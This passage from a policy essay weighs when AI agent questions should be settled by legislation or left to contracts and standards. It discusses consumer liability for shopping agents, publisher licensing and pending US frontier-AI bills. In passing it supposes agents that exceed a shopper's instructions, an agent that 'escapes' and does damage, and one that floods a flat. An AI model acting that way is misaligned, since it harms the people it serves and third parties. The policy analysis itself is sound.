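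So even if agent providers often refund mistaken purchases, they might not accept a legal duty to do so. The agreement ratings have a related weakness, because they rely partly on what firms do while they are on good terms.

Bernstein's finding is a weaker guide to consumer rules. A grain firm can negotiate its contracts, but a court that strictly enforces a shopper's contract holds the shopper to terms the store wrote. Charny has doubts even about the grain trade. He warns that cohesive groups within a trade association may write rules that favour themselves, and notes that a grain buyer cannot choose a seller outside the system.

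### A procedure for choosing

The proposed procedure below combines these points with role reversibility. The first step is to assess what people lose while a question stays open. If the parties can avoid or absorb the loss, and outsiders bear none of it, a legislature can wait. Otherwise, whether to legislate depends on the parties.

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| Reversible roles, no burden on outsiders | Leave it to standards and contracts |
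| Reversible roles, no burden on outsiders, but weak enforcement | Let the law enforce the agreed rule |
| Fixed roles, both sides organised | Try licensing or bargaining under a legal default |
| Fixed roles, one side dispersed or absent | Legislate |

A side is organised if someone can negotiate for it and credibly refuse a bad offer on its behalf. The Teamsters can do both for UPS drivers, but nobody can do either for online shoppers as a group. A legal default is the rule that applies if the two sides don't reach a deal.

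A rule may suit two parties with reversible roles but burden outsiders. The outsiders are then an absent side, so their part of the question belongs in the bottom row. Treating mixed roles as fixed is safer, since the party that rarely benefits may have no other protection.

The ratings did not clearly support the idea that reversible roles produce agreement, so the top two rows should apply only while the parties are actually agreeing. If two years pass without a common rule and losses are growing, a legislature has reason to reconsider legislating. The bottom row needs a similar check, because companies with fixed roles have readily accepted several rules that burden them little. Where most of them already follow such a rule, a statute may only need to bind the rest.

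### Three questions from earlier sections

The first case is whether a business's agent should accept tasks in A2A's format. A business can be on either side of such a request, and a firm that doesn't support the format can still send an email. No outsider is obviously worse off, so companies can settle the question themselves. Rules on protecting customers' data when agents exchange it are a separate question, because the customers are absent.

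A harder question is whether publishers should have a standard way to refuse the use of their pages in AI answers. The roles are fixed, but large publishers and AI companies are both organised and have already signed licences. They need the law to set a default. Suppose an AI company earns $5 million a year from using a publisher's articles in its answers, and this loses the publisher $2 million in advertising. If the law lets the publisher refuse, the company will pay between $2 million and $5 million for a licence. If the law lets the company use the articles freely, the publisher would pay at most $2 million to stop it, less than the company earns from them, so the company will keep using them without paying.

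The articles appear in AI answers either way, but the default determines who gets the money. A legislature therefore can't stay neutral by leaving the terms to bargaining. Small publishers need more help, since a travel blog that might earn $30 a month cannot afford to negotiate. The law could let an organisation license many small sites' pages together, as songwriters' societies license songs to radio stations.

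The last question is whether a consumer must pay when her agent exceeds its instructions. The procedure favours legislation here because shoppers are dispersed and few will sue over a purchase as small as a lamp. If one purchase in 500 goes wrong and the average loss is $90, a law that made agent providers pay would cost them an average of 18 cents per purchase. They could add that to their prices, while a single shopper has no comparable way to spread a $90 loss.

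Such a law is open to reasonable objections. Shoppers might give vaguer instructions if someone else paid for the mistakes, and nobody has published reliable error rates. Providers might also offer refunds voluntarily, as card networks did for fraud. A legislature could start with a modest default, such as extending the existing $50 limit for unauthorised debit card payments to agents' mistakes.

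### Making roles less fixed

Rule-makers can sometimes change the incentives that come with fixed roles, for instance with a reciprocity condition, which ties what a party may demand to what it grants. The Vienna Convention's rule on treaty exemptions is such a condition, and Parisi notes that it works without anyone having to retaliate.

A rule for shopping agents could copy it by barring any store that shuts out other companies' agents from sending its own agent to other stores. Amazon would then have to choose between excluding Perplexity's browser and running Buy for Me. The most Amazon could lose is the value of Buy for Me, and the rule would not affect a store without an agent.

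Another way is to settle the rule before the parties know which side of a dispute they will be on. Grain firms do this when they agree to arbitration on joining their association. AI laboratories could likewise agree now on who repairs the damage when an agent escapes, before one laboratory has a claim against another. Agreeing early would do little for shoppers and stores, who already know which side they will be on.

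A delayed start date may help too. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring large AI developers to undergo annual audits from 2028. By then, a company that only deploys models may be training its own, and a small developer may have grown large enough for the law to cover it. But a year and a half is too short for many companies to change roles, and developers won't become bystanders however long the delay is.

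Postponement also does little to lighten a burden. At a discount rate of 5%, a $10 million expense 18 months away is equivalent to $9.3 million today, and the benefits are discounted too. The main advantage is probably time to prepare, but people go without protection in the meantime. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) makes this criticism of the SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal that would mostly take effect after 18 months. The sponsors' draft partly addresses this by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost immediately.

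### Whether legislatures have the same problem

The strongest reason to doubt the procedure is that if developers and the people their agents injure can't agree, their representatives may not agree either. Developers can also afford more lobbyists. Suppose a rule would cost ten companies $1 million each and save a million people $20 each. The savings are twice the cost, but each company has a strong reason to lobby against the rule, and hardly anyone will write to a legislator to save $20.

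Unlike a standards body, a legislature can act without consensus. A majority can bind companies that lobbied against a law. In 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, opposed Connecticut's broad AI bill at a hearing and then asked the governor to veto it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that he signed it. California's employers likewise opposed rules on automated dismissals and lost.

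Legislation often fails, however. The EU withdrew its AI Liability Directive for lack of agreement. States enacted only 131 of the 1,134 state AI bills that CCIA counted in 2025, or about 12%, though CCIA cites these figures as evidence that companies face too many rules. Some of the failed bills probably duplicated others or had little support, so the figures don't measure how often industry wins.

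The procedure can identify questions that voluntary agreement is unlikely to settle well, but identifying them doesn't ensure that Congress will pass legislation. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### State laws that passed

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, the most capable models. Roles in frontier AI are almost completely fixed, because a few companies build the models and the public bears much of the risk.

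| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
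| FRONTIER Act | Being revised in the House | Independent audits, power to block dangerous models, no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Independent evaluation and federal approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Government testing inside companies, binding safety standards, developer liability |

The state laws mostly require companies to publish what they are doing about safety. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank report, calls this the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

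The largest developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily, so the laws added little to their burden. In 2024 California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to undergo outside audits. A year later he signed SB 53, which dropped both requirements and which Anthropic had endorsed. The developers and the public had the same roles in both years, so the lighter burden explains the change better than their roles do.

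The laws also cover few companies. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. A company that already takes precautions has reason to want its competitors to take them too. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) says that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" and that only legislation could impose independent monitoring on all of them.

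Illinois fits this account less well. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Newsom had rejected audits, among other things. The delay until 2028 may have made them more acceptable, and concern about AI had also grown by the summer of 2026.

### Federal bills that are pending

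All three federal proposals would go further than the state laws by setting up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That would include the owner of the flooded flat, if the agent ran on a model the law covers.

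None of these bills has passed, but that means little. Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act only on 3 December, and the sponsors of SAFE released their outline on 19 November. Unpassed bills also lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Much of the disagreement over FRONTIER has been about who makes the rules. FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that would have overridden (pre-empted) state laws on developing AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that this clause would have lasted three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its pre-emption clause made it worse than nothing.

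Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a shorter version as the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, but mostly left states free to regulate how people use AI. In November Trahan released a revision that made the federal rules a minimum, so stronger state laws would survive. SAFE would also set "a floor – not a ceiling", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

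This concession may gain one group of supporters but lose companies, which wanted a federal law largely because it would replace many state laws with one. With a federal minimum, they would have to follow the new law as well as the state ones. CCIA estimated in 2025 that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

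The politics of pre-empting state AI laws have changed a good deal. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. A year later, none of the three main proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws.

If the state laws passed because they imposed a light burden, FRONTIER should have a better chance than MONITOR or SAFE, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Its audits may still be contentious. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes NetChoice, an industry group, objecting that mandatory audits could put trade secrets at risk. If SAFE passed before FRONTIER, that would count against this explanation, unless another serious incident had changed the politics first.

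Even without a federal statute, the executive branch constrains AI developers. The Center for American Progress argues that Trump has taken control of the release of powerful models without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's approval system as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. So for some questions, the alternative to legislation is an unpublished decision by officials.

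### The case against early statutes

A legislature that acts early may lock in a bad rule. UETA, for example, has become outdated because its right to cancel a mistaken order covers a shopper's own mistake but apparently not her agent's. In Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports FRONTIER, says that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He would prefer a competitive market of independent verifiers whom the government can hold to account.

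Numerical thresholds become outdated especially fast. The July version of FRONTIER covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years, and the law will cover much smaller companies. Better training methods may also produce equally dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

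Early statutes can also favour established companies. If an audit costs $2 million, a developer with $500 million in revenue spends 0.4% of its revenue on it, while one with $10 million spends 20%. This is a good reason to exempt small developers, as New York does, or to increase duties with size, as FRONTIER would, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It is also a reason to be careful when the largest companies ask for regulation. They may be worried about safety, or they may want a rule that they already follow and their competitors don't.

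But waiting has its own risk, because voluntary rules can also become hard to change. *The Thin Boundary Between Custom and Law* (Zdybel, 2026) distinguishes rules that people design and can deliberately change from customs that develop without anyone in control. A legislature can amend a bad statute by majority vote, whereas replacing a bad standard may require thousands of companies to switch at roughly the same time. A legislature may be too divided to amend anything, though, which reduces this advantage.

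A statute can include an expiry date so that legislators have to reconsider it. If Fearon is right about bargaining, a temporary law should also be easier to pass. But its beneficiaries have to win again when it expires. An industry association will still have its lobbyists in five years, while the people who supported the law because an agent had recently injured them may have moved on.
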